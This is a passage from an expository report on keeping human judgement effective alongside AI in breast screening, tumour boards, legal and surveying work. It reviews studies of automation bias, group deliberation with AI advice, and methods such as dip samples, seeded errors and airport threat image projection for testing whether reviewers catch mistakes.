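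The arrangement beat a majority vote of three people in all six datasets, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, while using 28% to 44% fewer human decisions. One reason is that people tended to make the same mistakes as each other. In five of the six datasets, people's answers were closer to each other's than to the AI's, so replacing one of the three people with an AI added a more independent opinion.

That benefit disappears if the first reader quietly consults the same AI system beforehand. If two solicitors both started from the same chatbot's draft, their agreement would reassure a partner much less than if they had worked alone. An organisation that relies on separate opinions therefore has to keep them separate, for example by showing the AI's answer only after the practitioner has submitted theirs.

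### Warnings from other AI systems

A sole practitioner may have no colleague to give a second opinion. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which other AI systems provided something similar. The 72 physicians assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived each rating from three language models from different families.

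Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gap in the same team's earlier trial was about 14 points. Comparing the two results suggests that the warnings prevented a good part of the damage, although the trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The physicians received both kinds of warning together, so the trial cannot show whether the traffic light would have worked without the general accuracy figure.

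The traffic light also depends on the models making different mistakes. If all three shared ChatGPT's error, the light could turn green for a wrong answer, and the physician might then check that answer less carefully than with no light.

False alarms would be more of a problem in a clinic, where errors are much rarer than in the trial. Suppose 20 of 1,000 AI answers are wrong, and the light turns red for 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. The physician would see 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones, and might soon start to ignore them. A longer trial with few AI errors would show whether this happens.

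### AI as a reader in British screening

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens when an AI system replaces the second reader and people still arbitrate. They took past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres, kept the first reader's original decision, and used Google's AI as the second reader. Twenty-two experienced readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated as they normally would. Unlike the second person in Berger's arrangement, they could see the earlier opinions, including the areas the AI had marked.

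The final decisions were about as good as those of two human readers with arbitration. Because the AI disagreed with the first reader more often than a human colleague had, arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. Warren and colleagues still estimated that total reading time would fall by 36% and 44%, assuming that each arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

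The researchers also knew which women developed cancer over roughly the next three years. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged about a third of the cancers found between screening rounds or at the next round, while two human readers had flagged about 14%. Arbitration reduced these figures to about 8% and 6%, so most of the possible early warnings were lost.

In total, the arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it, and on 2,307 who did not. For each woman in the first group, they spared about 25 others an unnecessary recall. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a recall does and how much an earlier diagnosis would have helped.

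The arbitrators had reasons to doubt the AI. It had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 dismissed cancers whose location the researchers knew. The arbitrators could also compare many scans with the same woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI did not analyse. A shadow that has not changed in three years is less worrying than a new one. But the comparison may sometimes have misled them, since three-quarters of the 93 dismissed cancers had earlier images, against about half of all the AI cases that went to arbitration.

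Another design uses the AI as an extra reader after the usual human readings. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI flagged 1,345 cases for an extra review. Senior readers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers. That is about 122 extra reviews for each cancer found, but around 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading.

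### Fewer readings and better results in Sweden

The strongest evidence comes from a trial that reduced the number of human readings. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned Swedish women to standard double reading or to screening with AI support, and its final analysis covered 105,915 of them. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, describe how the score determined the reading:

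| Risk score | Human readers | Whether they saw the AI's marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | No |
| 8 to 9 | One | Yes |
| 10 | Two | Yes |

About 90% of scans had only one human reader, which cut the average from 2 readings per scan to about 1.1. Sánchez reports that the reading workload fell by 44.3% in the interim analysis of 80,033 women and by 44.2% in the full trial.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. A high rate suggests that screening is missing too much. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report these results:

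| | AI support | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it does not show that AI support reduced interval cancers. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the other group.

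Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial also cannot show which part of the new system helped, because it tested the risk score, the marks on the image and the concentration of readers on high-risk scans together.

Radiologists in the Swedish study saw the AI's marks on the riskiest scans, so the result does not support independent reading in particular. It shows that AI-first work can do well when the system is good, the readers are specialists and the task is narrow. It also counts against a general rule that more human readings make a decision safer, because two people read every scan in the comparison group and they missed more cancers.

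Results from everyday screening are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings after Denmark introduced AI, while reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the groups of women or readers may explain part of the gain.

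Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies, most of them simulations on past scans, with about a million screenings in total. Systems that used AI to sort scans reduced recalls by 11% and found as many cancers as conventional reading. Systems that replaced one reader with AI also found as many cancers, but their effect on recalls varied, and some of the saved work moved to arbitration.

### Reasons for a human reader when the AI is more accurate

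In breast screening, a routine human reading may soon add little accuracy. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, compared several ways of reading scans from the same 55,581 women. According to Sossavi and colleagues, AI as the only initial reader found 4.43 cancers per 1,000 women, with about half as many recalls as two radiologists, who found 4.50. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that scans the AI flagged went to a consensus conference, so people would still have examined the suspicious scans, but nobody would have had to read the rest.

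In the companion paper, Berger and colleagues give several reasons to keep people involved even when an AI is more accurate. The law often requires an accountable human, the public tends to want people to make serious decisions, and AI systems can fail in unexpected ways. These reasons require different amounts of human work.

Someone must be accountable for the result, but that person need not read every scan. The head of a screening service could be responsible for choosing the AI system, setting its limits and checking its performance, much as hospitals already take responsibility for laboratory machines. But where the law requires a licensed person to make each decision, the service cannot remove that person just because the AI is more accurate.

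The risk of unexpected failure is a good reason to keep some human reading. In the British study, fewer than 1% of the images used to train the AI came from Siemens machines, which make up 16% of the machines in the national programme. On Siemens images, the process with AI found fewer cancers than the one with two human readers, though the comparison included only 35 cancers. Warren and colleagues also cite evidence that a software upgrade to an X-ray machine can change how well an AI performs. Regular dip samples could reveal such a problem with much less work than reading everything twice, as long as the readers did not see the AI's answer.

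People also have to decide which errors matter most. An AI system gives each scan a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which a woman is called back. A lower threshold finds more cancers but also worries more healthy women. Even with better software, people would have to decide how many false alarms are worth one earlier diagnosis, but a screening service can decide this once for everyone rather than leave it to a radiologist for each scan.

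The hardest reason to assess is that people may want a human to decide. A defendant may reasonably object to losing their liberty because of a score, even an accurate one. But if people are right 70% of the time and an AI is right 95% of the time, having people approve every answer would add 61 errors per 1,000 cases. A patient awaiting the result of a cancer scan might not think a human decision is worth those extra errors.

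## Case conferences and panels that decide together

Second readers are useful because they form their opinions separately, but this also keeps them from sharing what they know. Suppose three specialists favour operating on a tumour, while a fourth opposes it because the patient's heart would probably not survive the anaesthetic. If they only vote, the operation goes ahead by three to one. But if they meet first, the fourth can explain the risk, and the other three will probably change their minds.

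Members of a case conference can pool information that would be lost if they only voted. They also have to give their reasons aloud, so a colleague can challenge a weak one, such as "the AI recommended it". If someone still disagrees, the group can record the objection in the minutes, so that anyone who reopens the case will know the experts were divided.

Groups often fail to use what their members know. In experiments that began with the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985, groups tended to discuss facts that everyone already had and neglect those that only one member knew. Junior members may keep quiet, and a hurried group may settle on the first plausible answer it hears, which could now come from an AI system.

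### One case at a tumour board

A tumour board is a case conference that recommends treatment for people with cancer. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence on Tumor Boards* describes regular meetings, often weekly, of medical oncologists, surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and radiation oncologists. A case typically goes through these steps:

1. The treating doctor registers the patient. At the university hospital in Mainz, Germany, the form covers the diagnosis, the stage of the cancer, scan and pathology reports, earlier treatment, other illnesses and the question for the board.
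2. A doctor checks that the file is complete and accurate.
3. At the meeting, the treating doctor presents the patient, the radiologist goes through the scans and the pathologist describes the tissue.
4. The specialists compare treatments. A surgeon may think the tumour is removable, for example, while a radiation oncologist points out that the patient has already had radiotherapy in the same place.
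5. The board agrees on a recommendation and records it.
6. The treating doctor discusses the recommendation with the patient, who can refuse it.

The details from Mainz come from *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026). The board's recorded recommendations had a median length of 20 words, which leaves little room for reasons or dissent. A South Korean hospital also records how far its specialists agreed. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports that agreement was high in 88 of 107 cases, moderate in 12 and low in 7. If the file includes this one-word rating, the next doctor can see whether a decision was close.

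### Ethics committees and appeal panels

A clinical ethics committee gives a hospital advice, usually non-binding, on questions such as whether to continue life support when the family and the doctors disagree. Its members often include nurses, lawyers, chaplains and lay people as well as doctors. They may agree on every medical fact and still disagree about what the patient would have wanted, and no later test can show who was right about that.

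An appeal panel, such as three judges reviewing a lower court's ruling, starts from someone else's decision. The judges learn that decision before they can form their own opinion, but they also hear from a party with a strong reason to find its faults. In many countries they can also publish a dissent, which later courts sometimes adopt. By contrast, tumour boards usually have nobody whose job is to argue against the proposed answer.

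Most experiments on groups and AI use questions whose answers researchers can check, so they are more relevant to tumour boards and appeals over facts than to ethics committees.

### Two experiments with opposite results

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked 326 online workers to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Some worked alone, and others discussed each case in a group chatroom until they all agreed on an answer. Before they began, all of them saw a prediction from COMPAS, a program that several American states have used to score defendants.

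When COMPAS was wrong, groups gave the same wrong answer 68% of the time, compared with 53% for individuals. They also agreed with it more often when it was right (76% against 63%). Overall, groups were correct in 57.8% of cases and individuals in 55.3%, which was not a significant difference.

The program judged only 57% of the defendants in the pool correctly, so following it more closely made little difference to accuracy. In 1,000 such cases, the groups' extra agreement with the program would gain about 74 correct answers and lose about 65. If the program had been right 90% of the time and people had followed it at the same rates, the groups would have gained about 117 correct answers and lost about 15. Discussion could then have improved overall accuracy while making people worse at catching the program's mistakes.

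In the chat logs, many groups opened with the program's prediction and some used it to break a tie, which may be why groups agreed with it so often. "Should we go with the machine?" one participant asked. Discussion also had benefits. Groups were more confident than individuals when they correctly rejected a wrong prediction. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, while groups were only 1.8 points less accurate.

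In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues found that groups relied less on AI advice than individuals did. They gave 46 students 19 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated chatbot, which was wrong on six. Its first nine answers were correct, to build trust. Everyone answered privately before seeing the advice. Groups were less likely than individuals to abandon a correct answer for the chatbot's wrong one.

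| | Chiang and colleagues | Natali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Predict whether a defendant will reoffend | Solve logic puzzles |
| People working alone | 93 | 22 |
| Groups | 92, with two or three members | Six or seven, with four members (the paper's figures conflict) |
| Private answer before the AI's | No | Yes |
| AI accuracy | 57% | 68% |
| What counted as relying on wrong advice | Giving the same wrong answer as the AI | Abandoning a correct answer for the AI's wrong one |
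| Reliance on wrong advice | Higher in groups | Lower in groups |

The experiments differ in too many other ways to conclude that private answers protected the students. A student who solves a puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, whereas nobody can prove that a stranger will reoffend. The measures also differ, because Chiang and colleagues counted every group decision that matched a wrong prediction, including mistakes the group would have made without the program. A better test would use one task and randomly assign some groups to answer privately first.

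Natali and colleagues' figures don't support their further conclusion that discussion with peers improved performance most. In the groups that discussed each puzzle before seeing the chatbot's advice, combining members' private answers, weighted by confidence, would have produced 38 errors in 76 answers. Discussion reduced the errors to 32, and seeing the chatbot's advice and talking for another minute reduced them to 19.

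Groups that talked before seeing the advice were harder to mislead, but they also rejected more good advice. They finished with 75% correct, compared with 79% for groups that saw the advice first, although those groups had started ahead. With so few groups, these differences could easily be due to chance.

The larger experiment is good evidence that discussion alone does not protect a group from bad AI advice. The smaller one supports a hypothesis worth testing, that people in a group resist bad advice better if each has already written down an answer. Neither experiment tested professionals who knew one another and were deciding about a real patient or client.

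### A tumour board that saw the AI's advice last

Buhr and colleagues did test professionals, at the head-and-neck board in Mainz. Two language models produced recommendations for 17 real patients, and the board saw the recommendations only after reaching its own decision. The ethics committee required this order and allowed the board to change a decision only if a model's output included something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

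The board amended its decision in one of 17 cases (6%, with a confidence interval from 0% to 29%). It added a follow-up examination after one of the models flagged a secondary scan finding that nobody had followed up. Buhr and colleagues estimate that a study would need 240 patients to detect an improvement in the board's recommendations.

Much of the other advice was poor. Board members rated one model's answers as potentially hazardous 27% of the time and the other's 17% of the time. One of the models invented a disease called "pulmocarcinoma". Both models were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, which kept patient data inside the hospital. They were much weaker than the best systems available in 2026, so a stronger model might have improved more decisions.

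The study had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so it can't show that deciding first protected the board. Buhr and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may find it harder to change a decision they have already made.

The only useful catch was a missing examination, not a better choice of treatment. A hospital could get the same benefit by having an AI system check each file only for gaps, several days before the meeting. The specialists would then have the examination result in time to discuss it, and none of them would have seen an AI recommendation. A good paper checklist might also have caught the gap.

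An older and much larger study used the same order. *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, tested IBM's Watson for Oncology with a tumour board in India. COCIR, an industry association, explains that the board made its decision, then saw Watson's recommendation with supporting evidence and gave reasons for any change. According to Chief Healthcare Executive, the board changed about 14% of its recommendations, and newer treatment options figured in 55% of the changes. This shows that an experienced board will reconsider a decision it has already made, but not that the changes helped patients. One of the investigators had previously worked at IBM Research.

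### Why agreement is a poor test

Researchers more often compare an AI system's recommendations with the decisions of a board that never saw them. Jo and colleagues did this for 107 cases of cancer of the pancreas, bile ducts and nearby organs. The first answers from four models agreed with the board's decisions in 48.6% to 72.9% of cases.

The top figure is less impressive than it looks. The board chose chemotherapy in 77 of the 107 cases, so a program that always recommended chemotherapy would have matched its decision 72% of the time. When the researchers repeated the question, between 13% and 30% of the repeat answers also differed from the first, depending on the model.

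Boards can be wrong too. Palzer, Genchev and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors*, compared two models with a German board in 100 cases and stressed that agreement did not measure clinical correctness. Four patients with bile duct cancer had surgery on the board's advice, although ChatGPT's advice had been more cautious about operating. An agreement rate counts all four disagreements the same way, but their outcomes differed. Surgeons completely removed the tumour in two patients, who were both still alive at the time of the study. The other two patients' tumours turned out to be inoperable, and both patients later died.

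Even if researchers knew the right answer in every case, they wouldn't know how the AI would affect the board. Suppose an AI agrees with a board in 80 of 100 cases. In the other 20, the board might correct ten of its own mistakes after seeing the AI's advice, replace ten good decisions with bad ones, or ignore the advice. In the 80, the board might see the AI's answer first and end the discussion before anyone mentions the patient's heart.

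A review, *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, found only one study, on follow-up treatment for stage II colon cancer, that reported how often a board changed its decisions after seeing the AI's output. The board changed its recommendation in about half the cases where it had disagreed with the AI, or about 15% of all cases, though these changes were not necessarily improvements.

A board could use disagreement with an AI to decide which patients to discuss for longer, without assuming that the AI is right. In the South Korean study, all four models differed from the board in 17 cases, and this was much more likely when the board had recorded low agreement among its own members. There were only seven such cases, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* also found that most mismatches arose in cases that called for an individual decision.

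### AI as devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against the favoured answer to test it. People can be reluctant to take this role because it may make them unpopular, and colleagues may not take an objection seriously if they know it is an act. If an AI system takes the role, at least nobody has to risk becoming unpopular.

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tested this with 120 groups, again using predictions of reoffending. This time members recorded private predictions, saw an AI model's prediction, discussed the case and voted again, with the majority deciding. In some groups, a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 argued against either the AI's prediction or the majority's initial view. It either asked a few questions at the start or joined in throughout.

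Only the chatbot that argued against the AI throughout made groups significantly more accurate than those with no devil's advocate, and the result barely passed the usual threshold (p = 0.047). The researchers tested four versions, so the chance that at least one would pass by luck was up to about one in five. None significantly reduced reliance on wrong predictions.

Members of the most accurate groups also rated their teammates' contributions as less precise and useful than members of groups without a chatbot did. Constant argument may have improved their decisions but made the work less pleasant. Some participants stopped listening when a chatbot repeated itself.

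A chatbot that always challenges an accurate AI would mostly challenge correct answers, so it would have the same problem as a warning light with many false alarms. A tumour board might do better to use a devil's advocate chatbot only when its members already disagree.

People also stay silent because of rank. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) put three "seniors" and one "junior" in each of 12 groups and told them that the seniors would decide whether the junior earned a bonus. An AI system added a counterargument after about every eight messages. Seniors and juniors both became more satisfied with the discussion and the decision, but the juniors did not feel significantly safer about speaking up. The study did not measure accuracy, and satisfaction is weak evidence of a better decision.

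### Advice from several AI systems

A board could instead consult several AI systems. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. The participants worked alone, predicting strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They made a prediction before seeing any advice.

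Three advisers gave better results than one for income (73.7% correct against 70.6%) and dating (68% against 64%), but not for reoffending. Five advisers were no better than one on any of the tasks.

Unanimous advice was hard to resist. The figures below cover cases where a participant had started with the right answer and most of the three advisers were wrong:

| Task | Kept the right answer when all three advisers were wrong | Kept the right answer when one adviser dissented |
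|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

Unanimity also made people more willing to correct their own mistakes when the advisers were right. Some participants treated agreement as evidence, which is reasonable if the advisers make different mistakes. Others said they felt pressure to go along with the majority.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that could consult two AI systems in a question-answering game. Teams switched to the right answer 82% of the time when both systems gave it, compared with 68% on average. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer in more than 10% of cases.

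A board that consults several systems should therefore see each system's answer, not just the majority view. It should also find out whether the systems share an underlying model, because they may then make the same mistakes.

### A procedure for the meeting

The evidence supports a meeting in five steps, although nobody has tested the whole sequence against an ordinary meeting.

| Step | What the members do | How far researchers have tested it |
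|---|---|---|
| Private opinions | Each member records a recommendation and the main reason for it | Natali and colleagues and the devil's advocate experiment both used this step, but neither compared it with skipping it |
| Discussion | Members share what they know and reach a provisional decision without AI advice | Natali and colleagues compared talking before and after seeing the advice, in very few groups |
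| AI output | The chair shows the AI's recommendation and reasons, including any disagreement between systems | Boards in Germany and India have worked this way; the effect of a dissenting AI comes from people working alone |
| Revision | Members reconsider, and anyone who changes their mind names the fact or argument responsible | Boards do change some decisions, but the evidence does not show whether patients benefit |
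| Recorded dissent | The minutes give the level of agreement and any remaining objection | None of these studies tested its effect on decisions |

Juniors could speak first in the discussion, before they know what their seniors think. Members could then revise their judgements in a second private vote, so that the group does not have to agree. Having to agree may have encouraged the chatroom groups to use COMPAS as a tiebreaker. If the board remains divided, the treating doctor and the patient should know that.

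Asking people to name what changed their minds extends the Mainz ethics committee's rule. Noticing a finding they had missed on a scan is a good reason to change a decision, but the AI seeming confident is not. However, the rule could make a board reject correct advice because its members don't understand the reasons behind it. A hospital with a very accurate system would need to check how often this happened.

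### The cost in specialists' time

Palzer and colleagues report that tumour boards usually last 60 to 90 minutes. The board in Mainz had a median of 11 members, so one meeting of that length would use 11 to 16.5 hours of specialists' time, not counting preparation.

Buhr and colleagues say that discussing the AI's recommendations took only a few minutes per case. If it took three minutes, 11 specialists would use 33 minutes of combined time on each case. At one amended decision in 17 cases, that comes to just over nine hours per amendment. The true rate is so uncertain that the figure could be under two hours, or there might be almost no amendments. Nine hours would be worthwhile if the amendment prevented a missed cancer, but not if it only changed the wording of a recommendation.

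If each private opinion takes two minutes, a board of 11 would spend another 22 minutes of combined time on each case. A procedure that protects independent judgement will probably lengthen these meetings unless the board discusses fewer cases in full, although many researchers hope that AI will make meetings shorter.

The board could save time by using the private opinions to sort the cases. If everyone recommends the same treatment, it could confirm that treatment quickly and spend longer on the cases where members disagree. It should still discuss a few randomly chosen unanimous cases, in case the members have all made the same mistake. One doctor could also review all the AI output and bring only missing facts and serious disagreements to the meeting. That doctor should not lead the first discussion, because they will have already seen the AI's answers.

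Other professions can make the same calculation. Three partners in a surveying firm who spend 20 minutes discussing a valuation use an hour of paid time. That is reasonable for a converted water tower with no comparable sales, especially if one of the partners once sold something similar. It is hard to justify for an ordinary house on an estate where ten others sold last year.

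## Testing whether human review catches errors

A firm or hospital can adopt any of these procedures and still not know whether its reviewers notice the AI's mistakes. For lawyers in England and Wales, neither the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) nor the Bar Standards Board offers a practical way to assess whether oversight of AI-assisted work is effective, as Fields and Hardwick noted in Legal Futures.

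In its guidance for solicitors and firms, *Effective supervision*, the SRA says that AI output needs "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement". The guidance includes no test of whether a review meets that description. In *Misuse of AI*, a warning notice from August 2026, the SRA explained that it sets standards without prescribing how firms should meet them.

That freedom is reasonable, since a sole practitioner and a firm with a thousand lawyers can't run the same checks. But the SRA also tells firms that having supervision arrangements is "necessary but not sufficient", because the supervision has to work. A firm that wants to show that its supervision works must choose its own measure, and investigators have no agreed figure to ask for if they doubt it.

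Four measures are available:

| Measure | What the firm counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often reviewers change or reject the AI's output | Whether they changed the right cases |
| Dip sample | Errors in a random selection of outputs | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |
| Seeded errors | How many planted mistakes reviewers catch | Mistakes that nobody thought to plant |
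| Blind re-review | How often a second practitioner, working from scratch, reaches a different answer | Mistakes that both practitioners make |

### Override rates

The override rate is usually the easiest measure to collect, because the software can log it, but it doesn't show whether reviewers catch the errors, even when it matches the error rate. Suppose 20 of an AI system's 1,000 outputs are wrong, and two reviewers each check all 1,000 and override 20, so the error rate and both override rates are 2%. One reviewer could correct all 20 errors and leave none, while the other could replace 20 correct outputs with wrong answers and leave 40 errors. A reviewer who picked 20 outputs at random would miss every error about two-thirds of the time.

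The weakest group in the KPMG study might have looked diligent on this measure, because they challenged the AI often, but over the wrong things.

A very low override rate can show that a reviewer missed errors, provided that the firm knows how often the AI is wrong. If 20 of 1,000 outputs were wrong and the reviewer overrode only five, at least 15 errors got through. The override rate limits how many errors the reviewer can have caught, but does not show that they caught any. To learn the AI's error rate, somebody has to check some outputs in full.

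### Dip samples

RICS requires surveyors to take dip samples when they value in bulk, but leaves the sample size to them. If a share *e* of the outputs is wrong, a random sample of *n* outputs has a probability of (1 − *e*)^*n* of containing no errors. The probability of finding at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If 2% of outputs are wrong, a firm that checks a sample of 50 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of finding at least one error. To raise that chance to 95%, it would need to check 149 outputs.

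| Share of outputs that are wrong | Chance that a sample of 50 contains an error | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 2% | 64% | 149 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 598 |

These figures assume a large batch and a checker who recognises every error. They also show that as the AI improves, reviewers have to check more outputs to find a mistake. Even if a sample of 50 outputs contains no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 6%.

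The selection has to be random, or at least outside the control of the person whose work it tests. The SRA tells supervisors who rely on samples to include work that the supervisee has not asked them to look at. One of its fictional cases shows what can happen without any sampling. Six paralegals advise clients on leases from a detailed template. The housing developer changes its standard terms, nobody updates the template, and the supervising partner never samples the advice. The mistake goes unnoticed for more than five years, and the firm is fined £15,000. A small sample would probably have caught it, because the template was wrong for every lease on the new terms. An AI system that was accurate when a firm bought it could go wrong in much the same way.

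Small samples are less suitable when each error could do serious harm. An earlier version of the SRA guidance gave the example of a legal aid firm whose supervisors checked only a few of their junior staff's files. The SRA did not consider this effective, because the sample could not cover every kind of work by every member of staff.

A dip sample taken before human review measures the AI's accuracy, while one taken afterwards measures the accuracy of what clients receive. If the later sample contains no errors, the reviewer might have corrected them all, or the AI might have made none. To measure how well the reviewer catches errors, the firm has to find outputs that the AI got wrong and see what the reviewer did with them. At an error rate of 2%, finding 40 such outputs would take about 2,000 full checks.

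### Seeded errors

A firm can test human review much more quickly by planting errors in the AI's outputs than by looking for real ones. It already knows which outputs are wrong, so it only has to count how many the reviewer catches. This test would soon expose 1.2-second reviews like those reported at Cigna.

A reviewer who catches 30 of 40 planted errors has a measured catch rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%. If 20 of the next 1,000 real outputs are wrong, and those errors are as easy to spot as the planted ones, the reviewer would miss about five, with a plausible range of three to eight. A colleague who catches 34 of 40 scores 85%, but chance could easily explain the difference. With 400 planted errors, the interval around 75% would narrow to between 71% and 79%.

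As in an examination, the firm must also count how many sound outputs the reviewer makes worse, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches 40 errors out of 40. Suppose the reviewer corrects 15 of the 20 errors in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs. If the reviewer also spoils 1% of the 980 sound outputs, that adds about 10 new errors and leaves about 15, which is still fewer than the 20 the AI made alone. If the reviewer spoils 2%, about 25 errors remain, and clients would have been better off without the review.

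In general, let *c* be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects and *s* the share of sound outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*s*

If the AI is wrong 2% of the time and the reviewer corrects 75% of its errors, review can spoil up to about 1.5% of sound outputs (*s*) before it adds more errors than it removes. This limit falls as the AI improves, to about 0.4% for the same reviewer when the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time. These limits count all errors equally, but a hospital might accept more errors overall if the reviewer caught the dangerous ones.

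Testing reviewers by planting errors in their cases requires a large caseload. If 2% of cases contain a planted error, a reviewer has to check 2,000 cases to encounter 40 errors, which would take a valuer with 50 jobs a month more than three years. A small firm could pool the results of all its staff, or give each person a set of old files to review in one afternoon, though people who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual.

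### Blind re-review

Some judgements, such as how much to add for a water tower's view, have no clearly wrong answer that could be planted as a test. These can be tested with a blind re-review, in which a second practitioner handles the whole case without seeing the AI's output or the first practitioner's decision. Blind re-review can also reveal problems that nobody anticipated, such as a type of property that the system consistently overvalues.

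Disagreements are hard to interpret because practitioners disagree without AI too. Suppose the re-reviewer's valuation differs from the AI-assisted one by more than 10% in 20 cases out of 100, while pairs of valuers who both worked unaided differ by that much in 12 out of 100. Only the other eight cases suggest that the AI has changed anything, and a third valuer would have to look at them because the AI-assisted figure may be the better one in some.

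Blind re-review of a case takes as much work as doing the job again, so a firm might keep it for a few difficult cases each month and use dip samples for routine work.

### Fake bombs in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. X-ray screeners check thousands of bags for weapons, but almost none contain one, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In threat image projection (TIP), software adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the UK's national aviation security programme regulates TIP for cabin baggage, and the company has supported it for more than 20 years.

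In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how airports test security screeners by inserting fake threats into X-ray images of bags. The fake threats usually appear in 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener suspects a threat, they press a button and the system immediately reveals whether it was fake. If it was, the system removes the fake image and the screener examines the real bag again. Otherwise, staff search the bag. The system records which fake threats each screener finds or misses. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise staff for their scores.

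Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. They first asked how many fake threats a screener must see before the score is reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation between screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. In the first two and a half years, about 100 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of roughly 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. Scores that have consequences for an individual should reach at least 0.8, which took 214 fake threats per screener on average over the four years.

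If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If a test with 100 fake threats has a reliability of 0.7, one with 200 would have a reliability of 0.82 and one with 40 would have 0.48. If lawyers or doctors varied about as much as these screeners, more than half of the variation in their scores on 40 seeded errors would be due to luck.

TIP scores predicted how well screeners did in the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items. A screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. An earlier, smaller study had found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another, so this study is better evidence that TIP measures a real skill.

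Threat image projection (TIP) is an imperfect measure of how well screeners detect real threats. Screeners did better on the fake threats than on the covert tests, so a TIP score of 90% does not mean that someone would find 90% of real bombs. At another airport, screeners judged that about a third of the TIP images looked artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that such images could undermine the method. Buser and colleagues also had no usable data on false alarms.

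It is less certain whether TIP makes screeners better. Scores rose over the four years until many screeners were close to the maximum, but they may have come to recognise the images, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year. There was no comparison airport without TIP. The high scores also made the test less useful, because it could no longer separate good screeners from very good ones. In the last six months, each screener would have needed to see 324 fake threats for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.8, and 82% had seen fewer. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

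Threat image projection can also mislead screeners. A screener who rarely sees a real threat may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it added no fake one. Covert tests guard against this. A law firm that planted errors to test its reviewers would also need occasional full checks of real work.

### Hospital AI committees

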